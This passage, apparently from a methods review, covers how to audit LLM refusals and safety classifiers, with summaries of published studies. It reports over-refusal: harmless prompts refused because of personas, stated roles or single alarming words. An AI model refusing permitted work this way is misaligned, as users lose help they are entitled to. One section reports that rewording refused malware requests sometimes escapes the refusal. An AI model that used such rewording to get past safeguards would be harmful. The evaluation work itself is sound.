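With more than two features, the VIF formula uses R² in place of r², where R² is the share of one feature's variation that all the others together predict. Suppose the number of alarming words has a correlation of 0.5 with each of three other features, which are uncorrelated with one another. Checking one pair at a time would miss most of the problem, because each pair gives a VIF of only 1.3, while all three features together give an R² of 0.75 and a VIF of 4.

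### Crossed designs

A crossed design combines every value of one feature with every value of another, ideally with the same number of prompts for each combination. Some features are easy to cross by editing the prompts. In the earlier set, where 19 of 20 medication prompts ended in a question mark, the auditor could write every base prompt both as a question and as an instruction, such as "Tell me how much paracetamol I can take in a day." Both forms would then be equally common in every topic, so REPID could no longer use the question mark as a proxy for the topic.

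For topic and length, let y₁₁ be the average change in refusal probability at the third alarming word for short medication prompts, y₁₀ for long medication prompts, y₀₁ for short prompts on other topics and y₀₀ for long ones. Then:

effect of topic = ½ [(y₁₁ − y₀₁) + (y₁₀ − y₀₀)]

effect of length = ½ [(y₁₁ − y₁₀) + (y₀₁ − y₀₀)]

interaction = (y₁₁ − y₀₁) − (y₁₀ − y₀₀)

If short medication prompts change by 0.80 and all the others by 0.05, topic and length each have an effect of 0.375 and the interaction is 0.75, which shows that neither feature is enough alone. In the uneven set of 100, "medication" and "short" would each classify 98 prompts correctly, and "short prompts about medication" would classify all 100 correctly, so the choice between these descriptions would depend on four prompts. Even in a balanced set, the interaction has four times the variance of either effect, so the auditor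 needs four times as many prompts to estimate it as precisely.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, independently varied three parts of a harmful request: its topic, the operation it asks for (such as explaining how to produce something) and a modifier such as "step by step". They used GPT-4o to neutralise or remove the parts in every combination, which made eight versions of each of 147 requests. They recorded how often seven open-weight models, working as agents, called a tool to fetch a web page named in the request.

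Neutralising the operation changed the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the modifier. Each of these figures uses all eight versions, so a crossed design is more efficient than three separate experiments. The effect of the operation ranged from −6 points in one model to 40 in another, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect in any single model. An auditor could use the same design with refusal as the outcome, although a tool call isn't the opposite of a refusal and these edits deliberately changed what the request meant.

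Some cells of the overlap table are hard to fill because the features are naturally linked. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines hidden instructions given to a model along with a role to play. In the original set, every harmful instruction clashed with the role and every harmless one fitted it. The researchers wrote the two missing combinations, and independent judges rated instructions from all four without knowing which combination each belonged to. Harmful instructions that fitted the role scored only 22.7 for harm, against 72.1 for those that clashed with it, so harm and fit were still partly correlated. An auditor should therefore build the overlap table from readers' ratings of the finished prompts instead of the values the prompts were written to have.

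A crossed design can also separate content from tone. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), an agent whose tool keeps failing receives a message that is either technical or reassuring, and written either in the first person or impersonally. Another control message contains the words of one reassuring message in random order. Shuffling would also be a useful control for alarming words, since a classifier that still blocks the shuffled prompt must be reacting to something other than a coherent request.

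Each additional two-valued feature doubles the number of versions of each prompt. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) crosses five such features, which makes 32 versions of every question. With 100 base prompts and eight runs per version, an auditor would need 25,600 runs.

Auditors usually separate correlated features by random sampling. They draw each feature's value independently, with every value equally likely, so any remaining correlation is due to chance and is typically about 1/√N for N prompts. With 400 prompts that is 0.05, and the VIF is barely above 1. But five two-valued features have 32 combinations, so 400 prompts give only about 12 or 13 for each. That is enough to study features singly or in pairs, but not to find a jump in refusals that occurs only when all five have particular values.

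### Pairs that change only the intent

Harmful requests usually contain more alarming words than harmless ones, so a classifier can do well by reacting to vocabulary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a guard model trained on pairs of prompts to prevent this. For each narrow type of harmful request, the developers generated a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, but changes the purpose. Each counterpart uses one of nine fixed angles, including legal, historical, clinical and journalistic. The source data contain about 156,000 counterparts.

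The developers also put the same wrappers, such as role play or a block of code, around harmful and harmless prompts. For an early version of the guard, they had translated only the harmful prompts, so it learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. They then translated the harmless prompts too.

The smaller of the two HaloGuard models averaged an F1 of 0.909 on seven benchmarks, higher than any of the other open guards in the comparison. Those guards differ from it in many ways besides their use of pairs, so the score doesn't show how much the pairs helped.

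For an audit, a single pair measures the effect of intent at fixed vocabulary. To measure the effect of vocabulary as well, the auditor needs four prompts:

| Intent | With an alarming phrase | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | How do I stop someone breaking in through my patio door? | How do I keep my patio door secure? |
| Harmful | How do I break in through my neighbour's patio door? | How do I open my neighbour's patio door while she's away? |

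A classifier that reacts to vocabulary will give different scores to the two columns, and one that reacts to intent will give different scores to the two rows. But a classifier can also learn to rely on words that signal a harmless purpose. If most harmless training prompts mention a statute, a clinic or a newspaper, it may pass any prompt that does. An auditor can test for this by adding the same framing to harmful prompts.

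### Screening first, then editing

Crossing features requires the auditor to know which ones to cross. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, start from a collection of texts and use edits only to test the patterns that survive a statistical screen:

1. GPT-4o reads texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each as a line of code that returns true or false, such as whether a sentence contains "never" or "no".
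2. A statistical test finds patterns associated with a label in one part of the data, using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Each pattern must pass again in the other part.
3. Among texts that contain the pattern but belong under a different label, the researchers check whether the classifier still chooses the associated label unusually often.
4. GPT-4o edits the pattern out. The line of code confirms that it has gone, and a second language model confirms that the correct label is the same.
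5. The researchers compare the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. A pattern passes if the average falls by more than 3 percentage points and the p-value is below 0.01.

In an audit of refusals, "refused" and "answered" would take the place of the labels in the second step.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, after training both to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The screen reduced 625 candidate patterns to ten. Editing confirmed nine of them for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a difference that a search of the data alone could not have revealed, because both models had learned from the same data.

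They also tested 13 patterns in film reviews, mostly words such as "terrible" or "excellent", and none passed. These words were strongly associated with the labels, but removing them while keeping the review's overall sentiment changed BERT's prediction by less than one point on average.

A pattern that fails the test may still matter. The pattern with the strongest association in the sentence data (an odds ratio of 10) failed for both classifiers. But only 27 edited texts were available to test it, and BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, about as much as for some of the confirmed patterns. The researchers calculated that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

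Some confirmed effects may also be overestimated. When a human reviewer checked 50 edited sentence pairs, the original label no longer clearly applied to five of them, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". A good classifier should become less confident of a contradiction after such an edit. If one edit in ten were like this and lowered the probability by 40 points, the average would fall by 4 points, enough to exceed the threshold.

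The edits also often removed several patterns from a text at once, so each pattern's measured effect can include the effects of others. In a set of online comments, all ten patterns passed for BERT when the researchers removed patterns jointly, but one failed when they removed it alone. An auditor who wants to attribute an effect to a particular feature should therefore remove only that feature.

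### A worked case: personas and false refusals

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested how much false refusals depend on the social group a prompt mentions, and how much on the task, the wording and the model. They used:

- 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability, such as "a Muslim person"
- three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference), rating politeness and rating offensiveness
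- nine paraphrases, made from three phrasings and three answer formats
- 16 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters

Combining every persona with every paraphrase would have made 135 versions of each text. The researchers instead drew ten random combinations per text, a method they call nested Monte Carlo sampling. Each model therefore received 127,010 prompts instead of about 1.7 million. The sample was well balanced. In the inference task, each persona appeared in between 1,937 and 2,121 prompts, where equal shares would have been 2,000.

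The models ran at temperature zero, and a reply counted as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". No human checked these labels. The average false refusal rate was 14.68% for offensiveness, 5.64% for politeness and 1.37% for inference. The offensiveness average is high mainly because Llama2-7B refused 77% of those prompts and Llama2-13B refused 87%, while the median model refused about 2%.

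To compare the four sources of variation, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used a sensitivity index based on the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, a measure of how far one distribution has to move to become another. For a yes-or-no outcome it reduces to

ι(X) = Σ_x P(x) |p_x − p| / [2p(1 − p)]

Here p is the overall refusal rate, p_x is the rate when X has the value x, and P(x) is the share of prompts with that value. The index is 0 if X makes no difference and 1 if it completely determines which prompts the models refuse. Calculated from the published refusal rates, the index is about 0.68 for the choice of model and 0.34 for the task. The researchers ranked persona third and paraphrase last.

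They also fitted a logistic regression, in which each coefficient is a change in the log-odds of refusal. Compared with the inference task, the offensiveness task multiplied the odds of refusal by 64 (coefficient 4.16) and the politeness task by about 8 (2.06). Compared with an atheist persona, a Black persona multiplied the odds by 14 (2.62) and a White persona by 9 (2.18), while "a man" made almost no difference. Two Qwen2.5 models had coefficients of −19.34, but they refused so rarely that the data cannot determine how negative these should be.

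Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues concluded that earlier work had overestimated the effects of personas, and that other factors might explain them. Their ranking shows that someone studying only one or two models could have reached almost any answer. But the persona index compares the 15 personas with one another, not with prompts that mention no persona. The regression has no interaction terms, so it assumes that a persona or a paraphrase shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every model.

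The results for offensiveness suggest that this assumption is badly wrong:

| Model | Persona, free answer | Persona, label only | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 74% | 94% | 75% |
| Llama3-8B | 55% | 8% | 9% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 52% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 40% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

The "label only" column combines the two stricter answer formats, with figures calculated from the published rates and prompt counts. Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma2-9B almost never refused unless the prompt both mentioned a persona and allowed a free-form answer. Llama2-13B refused more often under the stricter formats. These opposite effects partly cancel when the results are pooled, which helps explain why paraphrase ranked last even though the answer format largely determined whether some models refused.

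Adding a persona also changed the request. The prompts ask how a member of the group would label a text, so a model may have refused because its training discourages generalising about groups, rather than because of who the user is.

The study's 16 models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less than older ones, but Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) tested four small models, most of them newer, and kept the request the same while varying what users said about themselves. They combined each of four openings with 200 harmless prompts on each of five sensitive topics. Opening with "I am a defense lawyer" or a claim to work for a supreme court significantly raised refusals in Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus. Qwen 3 almost never refused with any opening.

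Kucherenko and colleagues also tested prompts with and without the supreme court opening in different languages. Averaged over the five topics, the opening raised Apertus's refusal rate from 1.6% to 25% in French but only from 2.0% to 3.8% in German. A stated role can therefore still have a large effect, and an auditor who tested Apertus only in German would have missed most of it.

### What design cannot fix

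Some features cannot be changed one at a time. A prompt's length is the number of alarming words plus the number of other words, so changing any one of the three changes at least one of the others. Cutting two harmless words from the paracetamol question to make room for "without overdosing" keeps the length the same but removes some of the question's content. Edits can also change the tone, since a question about overdosing sounds more anxious than one about a daily dose.

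Other combinations can't form a natural sentence. For example, a five-word prompt has no room for four alarming words and a polite greeting. Nawal and colleagues could use only 147 of their 296 requests because the rest did not divide into the three parts. If the auditor writes prompts with these combinations anyway, the results involve extrapolation, but if the auditor leaves them out, the findings apply only to the remaining combinations.

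A language model that rewrites prompts also makes changes it wasn't asked to make. The HaloGuard developers found that generated prompts tended to be longer than requested. *RATE* (2024), a method for studying the models that score replies during training, corrects for such changes by rewriting twice. Suppose a system refuses a prompt with alarming words 60% of the time. A language model rewrites the prompt without them, and the rate falls to 25%. It then rewrites that version to put them back, and the rate rises only to 45%. Comparing the first rewrite with the original puts the effect of the alarming words at 35 points, but comparing the two rewrites puts it at 20. The other 15 points come from incidental changes, such as tidier grammar. The correction works only if those changes have the same effect in both rewrites.

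Unrecorded features can stay confounded with the base prompts' tags even in a perfectly balanced table. If all the medication prompts came from a patients' forum and the others from a search log, medication prompts of every length would share the forum's style. Drawing each topic's prompts from several sources would separate style from topic, but an auditor would have to suspect the problem first.

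## What published audits of refusal have found

A search of research papers from 2025 onwards found no audit that draws response curves for a safety classifier, though published studies cover parts of the procedure. Several edit many base prompts and count the refusals, but they mostly report averages. Their figures still show where refusals are uneven, and some can be used to check how sharply refusals change.

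### The nearest thing to response curves

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) plots how the probability a guard model assigns to "unsafe" changes as a prompt is revealed step by step from left to right. It does this for four guards on three versions of a request for credit card details. It also traces every prompt in XSTest, a benchmark containing harmless prompts with alarming wording, along with harmful counterparts.

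In the three examples, the phrase "credit card details" had the most influence on the verdict, and moving it within the sentence could reverse that verdict. The conventional guards' confidence also became very high as soon as a harmful-looking phrase appeared, even when the rest of the prompt made the phrase innocent.

These plots have one curve per prompt, with the amount of text revealed on the horizontal axis. Each step changes the length, wording and meaning together, so these are not response curves in the sense used here. A jump may also be correct, since "How to kill" deserves more suspicion than the full question "How to kill a python process". A high score halfway through is therefore a fault only if it persists to the end. Lek and colleagues expected confidence to grow gradually as evidence accumulates, but that is a poor standard when the decisive word comes last.

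Comparing the guards' final verdicts on the three versions comes closer to a response curve, where the feature is the position of the phrase. But three versions of one request are only an illustration, and the paper uses them to argue for its own guard, LLaDA-Guard. That guard calculates whether the prompt's words better fit the label "safe" or "unsafe", instead of predicting a one-word verdict.

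An auditor could still use the method to choose features. If a guard's score jumps at the same phrase in many prompts, that phrase is a good candidate for editing.

### Rewording requests that a model refuses

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) tested how well refusals hold up when requests are reworded. The study began with about 65 requests for malicious material, such as ransomware notes and keylogger code, that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 refused. Heverin wrote 25 rewordings of each request, sent each rewording once, and labelled the replies by hand as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Either kind of compliance counts as an escape.

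| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base prompts | 65 | 66 |
| Runs | 1,625 | 1,649 |
| Runs that escaped | 71 (4.37%) | 87 (5.28%) |
| Base prompts with at least one escape | 18 (27.7%) | 21 (31.8%) |
| Share expected if every run had the same chance of escaping | 67% | 74% |

The last row is a calculation from the published rates. If every run on GPT-4o had a 4.37% chance of escaping, the share of base prompts with at least one escape in 25 runs would be

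1 − (1 − 0.0437)²⁵ = 0.67

The actual share was less than half of that, so the escapes were concentrated in fewer prompts. Those prompts averaged about four escapes in 25 runs.

This shows that the base prompts differed from one another, but not that the rewording caused the escapes. Heverin checked that each base prompt was refused, but reports no repeated runs of the base prompts for comparison. A model that refused a request 84% of the time, however it was worded, would probably pass that check and then produce about four escapes in 25 runs. Some rewordings may also have made the request milder, in which case a fuller answer was not necessarily a mistake.

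The kind of material requested seemed to matter a great deal:

| Material requested | Escapes, GPT-4o | Escapes, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware text | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Keylogger code | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| Other or mixed | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| Malware code | 0% | 0% |

But Heverin does not say how many base prompts there were of each kind, and the numbers may be very small. A single ransomware prompt with four escapes in 25 runs on one model and six on the other would produce exactly 16% and 24%. The zeros could also be due to chance. If there were only five malware prompts, each with the average prompt's 27.7% chance of having at least one escape, there would be about a 20% chance that none of them had any. Heverin still found a difference in a regression that allowed for the clustering of runs within base prompts, but such corrections are unreliable when there are few base prompts.

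The style of rewording had a weaker association with the outcome. Heverin found a Cramér's V of 0.079 for GPT-4o and 0.088 for GPT-4.1, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association).

Heverin also concluded that GPT-4o enforces refusals more tightly than GPT-4.1, but the evidence is thin. The two models' escape rates differ by 0.9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.75 points even if every run is treated as independent.

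### Refusal boundary entropy

Heverin proposes a measure of instability called refusal boundary entropy. It is the Shannon entropy of the outcomes for a set of rewordings:

H = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the share of runs with outcome k. Entropy is zero if all runs have the same outcome. With three possible outcomes, entropy is highest when all three are equally common, at log₂ 3, or about 1.58.

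Across all of GPT-4o's runs, 95.6% were refusals, 1.0% were partial compliance and 3.4% were full compliance, which gives an entropy of 0.293. The same calculation for GPT-4.1 gives 0.346. Heverin also calculated the entropy of each base prompt separately, and the median was zero for both models because most base prompts had no escapes.

The pooled entropy does not show whether a model's answers are concentrated on a few base prompts. If a model answers 10% of the rewordings of every base prompt and refuses the rest, the pooled entropy and the entropy of each prompt are both 0.47. If it instead answers every rewording of 10% of the base prompts and none of the others, the pooled entropy is still 0.47, but the entropy of each prompt is zero. Comparing the pooled entropy with the average for individual prompts therefore shows how much the outcome depends on the base prompt.

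Entropy for a single prompt also does not depend on the direction or order of the responses. It is 0.72 whether a model refuses 20 of 25 versions or answers 20 of them. If the versions were ordered from 1 to 25 along some feature, entropy would be the same whether the model answered five versions at one end, which would be a jump, or five scattered ones. An auditor can use entropy to find unstable prompts, but needs a response curve to find where the change happens.

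Heverin's rewordings have no natural order, so the results for a base prompt could not form such a curve anyway. The rewordings are closer to control paraphrases.

### Requests of rising severity

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, comes closer to an ordered feature. The study has 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, at five levels of harm:

| Level | Description | Requests |
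|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clearly safe | 50 |
| 2 | Edgy but benign | 50 |
| 3 | Borderline | 100 |
| 4 | Likely harmful | 50 |
| 5 | Clearly harmful | 50 |

Each request has three wordings. Gondil asked a model to predict whether it would refuse, then sent it the same text in a fresh conversation and compared the prediction with the reply. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B.

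The refusal rate was 0.3% at level 3 and 57% at level 4. Gondil does not say which model these figures describe. They probably describe Sonnet 4, because Gondil uses them to explain why most errors were predictions of refusals that did not happen. That was true of 60 of Sonnet 4's 63 errors, but only 45 of GPT-5.2's 100.

Gondil concludes that behaviour is rarely ambiguous and clusters into "almost always comply" and "almost always refuse", with fairly sharp transitions. The evidence is that at most one request per model had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But with three replies per request, the only possible rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, so this gap would appear however the model behaved. A request that a model refused exactly half the time would show a rate of 33% or 67% three times in four, and 0% or 100% otherwise.

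The number of split requests, meaning those with one or two refusals out of three, is more informative. GPT-5.2 had 75, a quarter of the set. Each Claude model had between 32 and 38, and Llama had 18. If a request's refusal probability is p for every wording, the chance of a split is

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

The chance of a split is never more than 0.75, so on this assumption GPT-5.2's 75 splits would take about 100 requests that it refuses half the time, or more if its refusal rate were further from one half. Alternatively, the model may have responded consistently to each wording but differently to different wordings. One reply per wording is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but neither fits the claim that the model nearly always gives a request the same response.

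The same formula gives reason to doubt that Sonnet 4 has a sharp transition. If all 50 requests at level 4 had a refusal probability of 0.57, about 37 of them would split, which is close to the number of splits Gondil found in each Claude model for the whole set. If the 0.3% at level 3 is Sonnet 4's, it is one refusal in 300 replies, so level 3 can account for only one split. Levels 1 and 2 probably account for almost none. So unless the model was inconsistent on the clearly harmful requests, most of its splits were at level 4, where its behaviour looks mixed.

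Each level contains different requests, so the step from 0.3% to 57% is not a jump in any single prompt's response curve. Levels 3 and 4 may differ in length or vocabulary as well as harm. Level 5 also differs in source, since its requests come from AdvBench, an existing set of harmful prompts.

The result also depends on the study's choice to count partial refusals as refusals. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy at predicting its own behaviour fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changed. GPT-5.2 must therefore have given many partial refusals, and its refusal rates could be very different under the stricter rule.

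Gondil's results suggest that asking a model where its boundary lies, which could save an auditor runs, works worst near that boundary. On split requests, GPT-5.2 predicted its own response correctly 66% to 69% of the time, while always guessing the most common of the three outcomes would be right 67% of the time. The two Claude models did somewhat better, at 75% to 79%.

A model's stated confidence may still help the auditor decide how to divide runs among prompts. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct. Its overall accuracy of 95.7% implies that only about 80% of its other predictions were correct, so the auditor could run those prompts more often. This would help little with GPT-5.2, which gave its highest confidence to 80% of its wrong predictions.

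### A classifier's scores across levels of suicide risk

Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, studied a classifier directly. They collected 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in crisis and ran them through OpenAI's moderation model. A psychiatrist had placed each post on a four-level scale:

- Indicator: the post mentions suicide but shows no personal risk (127 posts).
- Ideation: the writer has passive thoughts of suicide or is in serious distress (54).
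- Behavior: the writer is actively considering suicide and shows signs of intent (123).
- Attempt: the post describes an attempt or immediate danger (212).

Blocking would be the wrong response to most of these posts. A platform needs the score to decide how urgently to offer help, so the score should rise with the level.

The median self-harm score rose at every level, but the scores overlapped heavily, especially between Ideation and Behavior. When Krishnan and colleagues combined the model's three self-harm scores and divided the result into four bands, 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts fell in the Attempt band. The F1 score, averaged over the four levels, was 0.395, compared with 0.562 for Claude Haiku 4.5 with instructions written by the psychiatrist.

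Part of this poor result comes from the bands, whose cut-offs Krishnan and colleagues set by eye. In the single-score version, the lowest cut-off was 0.10, which they describe as below the middle half of the Indicator scores. More than three-quarters of the Indicator posts therefore scored too high for their own band. Better cut-offs would probably improve the result, as Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge, but could not remove the overlap.

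The comparison also favours Claude, because the same psychiatrist wrote the scale, labelled the posts and wrote Claude's instructions, whereas OpenAI built its model to flag content, not to grade clinical risk. Two other psychiatrists labelled a sample of 20 posts and never differed from the first by more than one level, but only the first psychiatrist labelled the other 496.

The moderation model's F1 was 0.860 on the simpler task of separating the two upper levels from the two lower ones. Calling every post high-risk would already score 0.79, because 335 of the 516 posts belong to the upper levels.

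The model did much worse on a second set of 405 single sentences written by a clinician, with an F1 between 0.40 and 0.43 on the same task. Only a third of those sentences belong to the upper levels, so labelling every sentence high-risk would score 0.50. Krishnan and colleagues attribute the low result to false alarms on lower-risk sentences, but false alarms alone cannot push F1 below 0.50, so with their cut-offs the model must also have rated at least 18% of the high-risk sentences too low.

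So the score depends on something besides severity, and the difference between long posts and single sentences suggests that length or style affects it. The study cannot identify the cause because each level contains different posts. A clinician could find out more by writing a long and a short version of one post at each of the four levels. Because the moderation model returns a continuous score, these eight versions would be enough to draw two response curves.

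### One alarming word

In the study of feared words that gave the earlier figure of 10 to 49 percentage points, Zhang and colleagues took 321 harmful prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused at most 80% of the time. They inserted one of 99 alarming words unrelated to the request, left the rest of the prompt unchanged, and ran each version ten times. The refusal rate rose by 32 percentage points with the word at the start of the prompt, 18 in the middle and 30 at the end.

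They then tested all eight models on 130 of these prompts that every model had answered at least some of the time:

| Model | Refusal rate, unedited prompt | Rise with one alarming word at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 10% | 10 points |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22% | 38 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22% | 37 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17% | 46 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22% | 49 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3% | 29 points |
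| Gemma-4-E2B | 4% | 18 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 4% | 11 points |

The larger Qwen models were at least as sensitive as the smaller ones, so increasing size up to 27 billion parameters doesn't seem to remove this weakness. The additional refusals were correct because the requests were harmful, but they show that the models were reacting to something other than the request.

These figures compare the edited prompt with the unedited one, so part of the rise could come from adding any stray word. Zhang and colleagues controlled for this in a separate test on Qwen3.5-4B. They took 20 harmless prompts that the model refused less than 1% of the time and appended either one of ten strongly feared words, mostly sexual terms and slurs, or a matched neutral word. Refusal rates ranged from 26% to 58% across the feared words, but were at most 2% for nine of the neutral words and 9% for the tenth. On average,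 the feared words raised refusals by 37 percentage points more than the neutral ones, so adding a stray word explains very little of the rise in this test.

The 37 points describe an extreme case, though. Zhang and colleagues ranked 71,583 words by how far each shifts the model's internal activations towards refusal, and the ten words came from the very top of that ranking. The model also seems to have misinterpreted the prompts, since in 98.6% of its refusals it treated the stray word as part of the user's request. Yet it could often identify the accidental word when Zhang and colleagues asked it to in a separate conversation.

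The ranking depends on the base prompts. When the researchers appended words to harmless prompts that the model already tended to refuse, "hack" ranked above 99% of words and "bomb" above 97%. With ordinary harmless prompts, "hack" ranked near the middle and "bomb" above only 70%. This looks like an interaction between the word and the prompt, although the ranking measures activations, not refusals. An auditor who tests alarming words only on plainly innocent prompts could miss the effect of "hack" on prompts the model is closer to refusing.

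Of the studies of chat models, this one comes nearest to measuring response curves. Each base prompt was run ten times with the word and ten times without it, so its curve has two points. That is enough to measure one step but not to compare it with neighbouring steps, and with so few runs the standard error on each prompt's change is as high as 0.22. The published plots show the distribution of refusal rates before and after the edit and the share of prompts whose rate rose or fell. They do not describe the prompts whose rates rose most, which an auditor would want to know about next.

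### The group that a request targets

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, varied the group that a harmful request is about. They wrote 800 templates asking for insulting or discriminatory text and inserted 41 groups into each: 21 nationalities, 10 religious groups, 5 genders and 5 sexual orientations. They sent the 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and tested Gemini with its adjustable safety filter off and at its "block only high" setting.

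All the models refused these requests more often for some groups than for others, whereas a consistent policy would refuse them whichever group they named. Refusals were most frequent when the target was transgender people, Mexicans, Jews or Muslims, and least frequent when it was men, Americans, Canadians, French people or Taoists. The groups with low refusal rates had less protection because the models let through more harmful requests that targeted them.

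The differences between groups were statistically significant for every model and category except gender in GPT-4o. The p-value for that case is 0.087 in the paper's text and 0.209 in its appendix. Neither is significant, and the appendix value matches the published test statistic. Cramér's V, calculated from the published statistics, was 0.04 for gender in GPT-4o and 0.33 in Llama.

Khorramrouz and Levy report that turning on Gemini's safety filter had little effect on the overall mix of refusals and answers. But the chi-squared statistics, which measure how strongly the response depends on the group, roughly doubled in all four categories. The filter may therefore have made Gemini treat groups less equally. They do not explain how they counted replies that the filter blocked, so checking this would require a test that records blocks separately.

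Khorramrouz and Levy also combined groups into 24 pairs, such as "Mexican men", and inserted them into 400 of the templates. When both groups had high refusal rates, the rate for the pair usually fell between the two. Adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion with a low refusal rate often raised the rate considerably. In GPT-4o, some pairs had higher rates than either group alone.

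These results suggest that effects interact rather than simply add up, but an auditor can't measure the interactions without the refusal rate for the same template with neither group named. The study did not include that version.

The replies also came from a single run at a temperature well above zero, so chance affects the results for each template. Judging from the appendix, GPT-4o refused 644 templates for all 5 genders but only 430 for all 21 nationalities. Part of that gap arises because 21 versions of a template give the model more chances than 5 to answer at least one. If a model refuses a template 97% of the time regardless of the group named, it will refuse all 5 versions 86% of the time and all 21 only 53% of the time. On some templates, the apparent difference between nationalities may therefore be due to chance.

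A keyword filter identified most refusals, and each model classified the rest of its own replies. Compared with human labels, the resulting labels are reliable for outright refusals (F1 of 0.98) but poor for partial refusals and for compliance (about 0.55). The significance tests use all three labels, so some of the measured difference between groups could come from how the models judged their own disclaimers.

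### Where the studies agree

The studies of chat models all found that refusal rates vary widely between kinds of prompt, which an overall rate does not show. Like the persona study, they also found that models differ greatly in what triggers a refusal. An auditor should therefore not assume that a subgroup found in one system exists in another.

Published audits seem to disagree about how much wording affects refusals. Heverin found that the style of rewording made little difference, while Zhang and colleagues found that one word could make a very large difference. The starting points probably explain much of this. Zhang and colleagues chose prompts that the models often answered. In Qwen3.5-9B, one word raised the refusal rate from 17% to 63%, which adds about 2.1 to the log-odds. Heverin chose prompts that the models refused. Subtracting 2.1 from the log-odds would lower a refusal rate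 of 99.5% only to 96%. Wording may therefore affect the log-odds about as much in both audits, even though it changed the refusal rate much less in Heverin's.

None of the studies demonstrates a jump along an ordered feature while the rest of the prompt stays fixed:

| Study | What varies within one base prompt | Versions | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lek and colleagues | Amount of text revealed | One per step | One score |
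| Heverin | Wording, in no order | 25 | 1 |
| Gondil | Wording, in no order | 3 | 1 |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Nothing | 1 | One score |
| Zhang and colleagues | One alarming word, absent or present at one of three places | 4 | 10 |
| Khorramrouz and Levy | Group targeted, in no order | 41 | 1 |

There is therefore much better evidence that refusals are uneven than that they change abruptly. Gondil's figures for harm levels look most like an abrupt change, but they compare different requests, and the split verdicts suggest that behaviour is mixed at level 4.

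Khorramrouz and Levy have published their prompts, which include a version of each template for every group, so an auditor could study refusals more closely without writing many new prompts. The auditor could run each version several times, treat the results for a template as its response profile, and use REPID to find which kinds of request produce the largest differences between groups.
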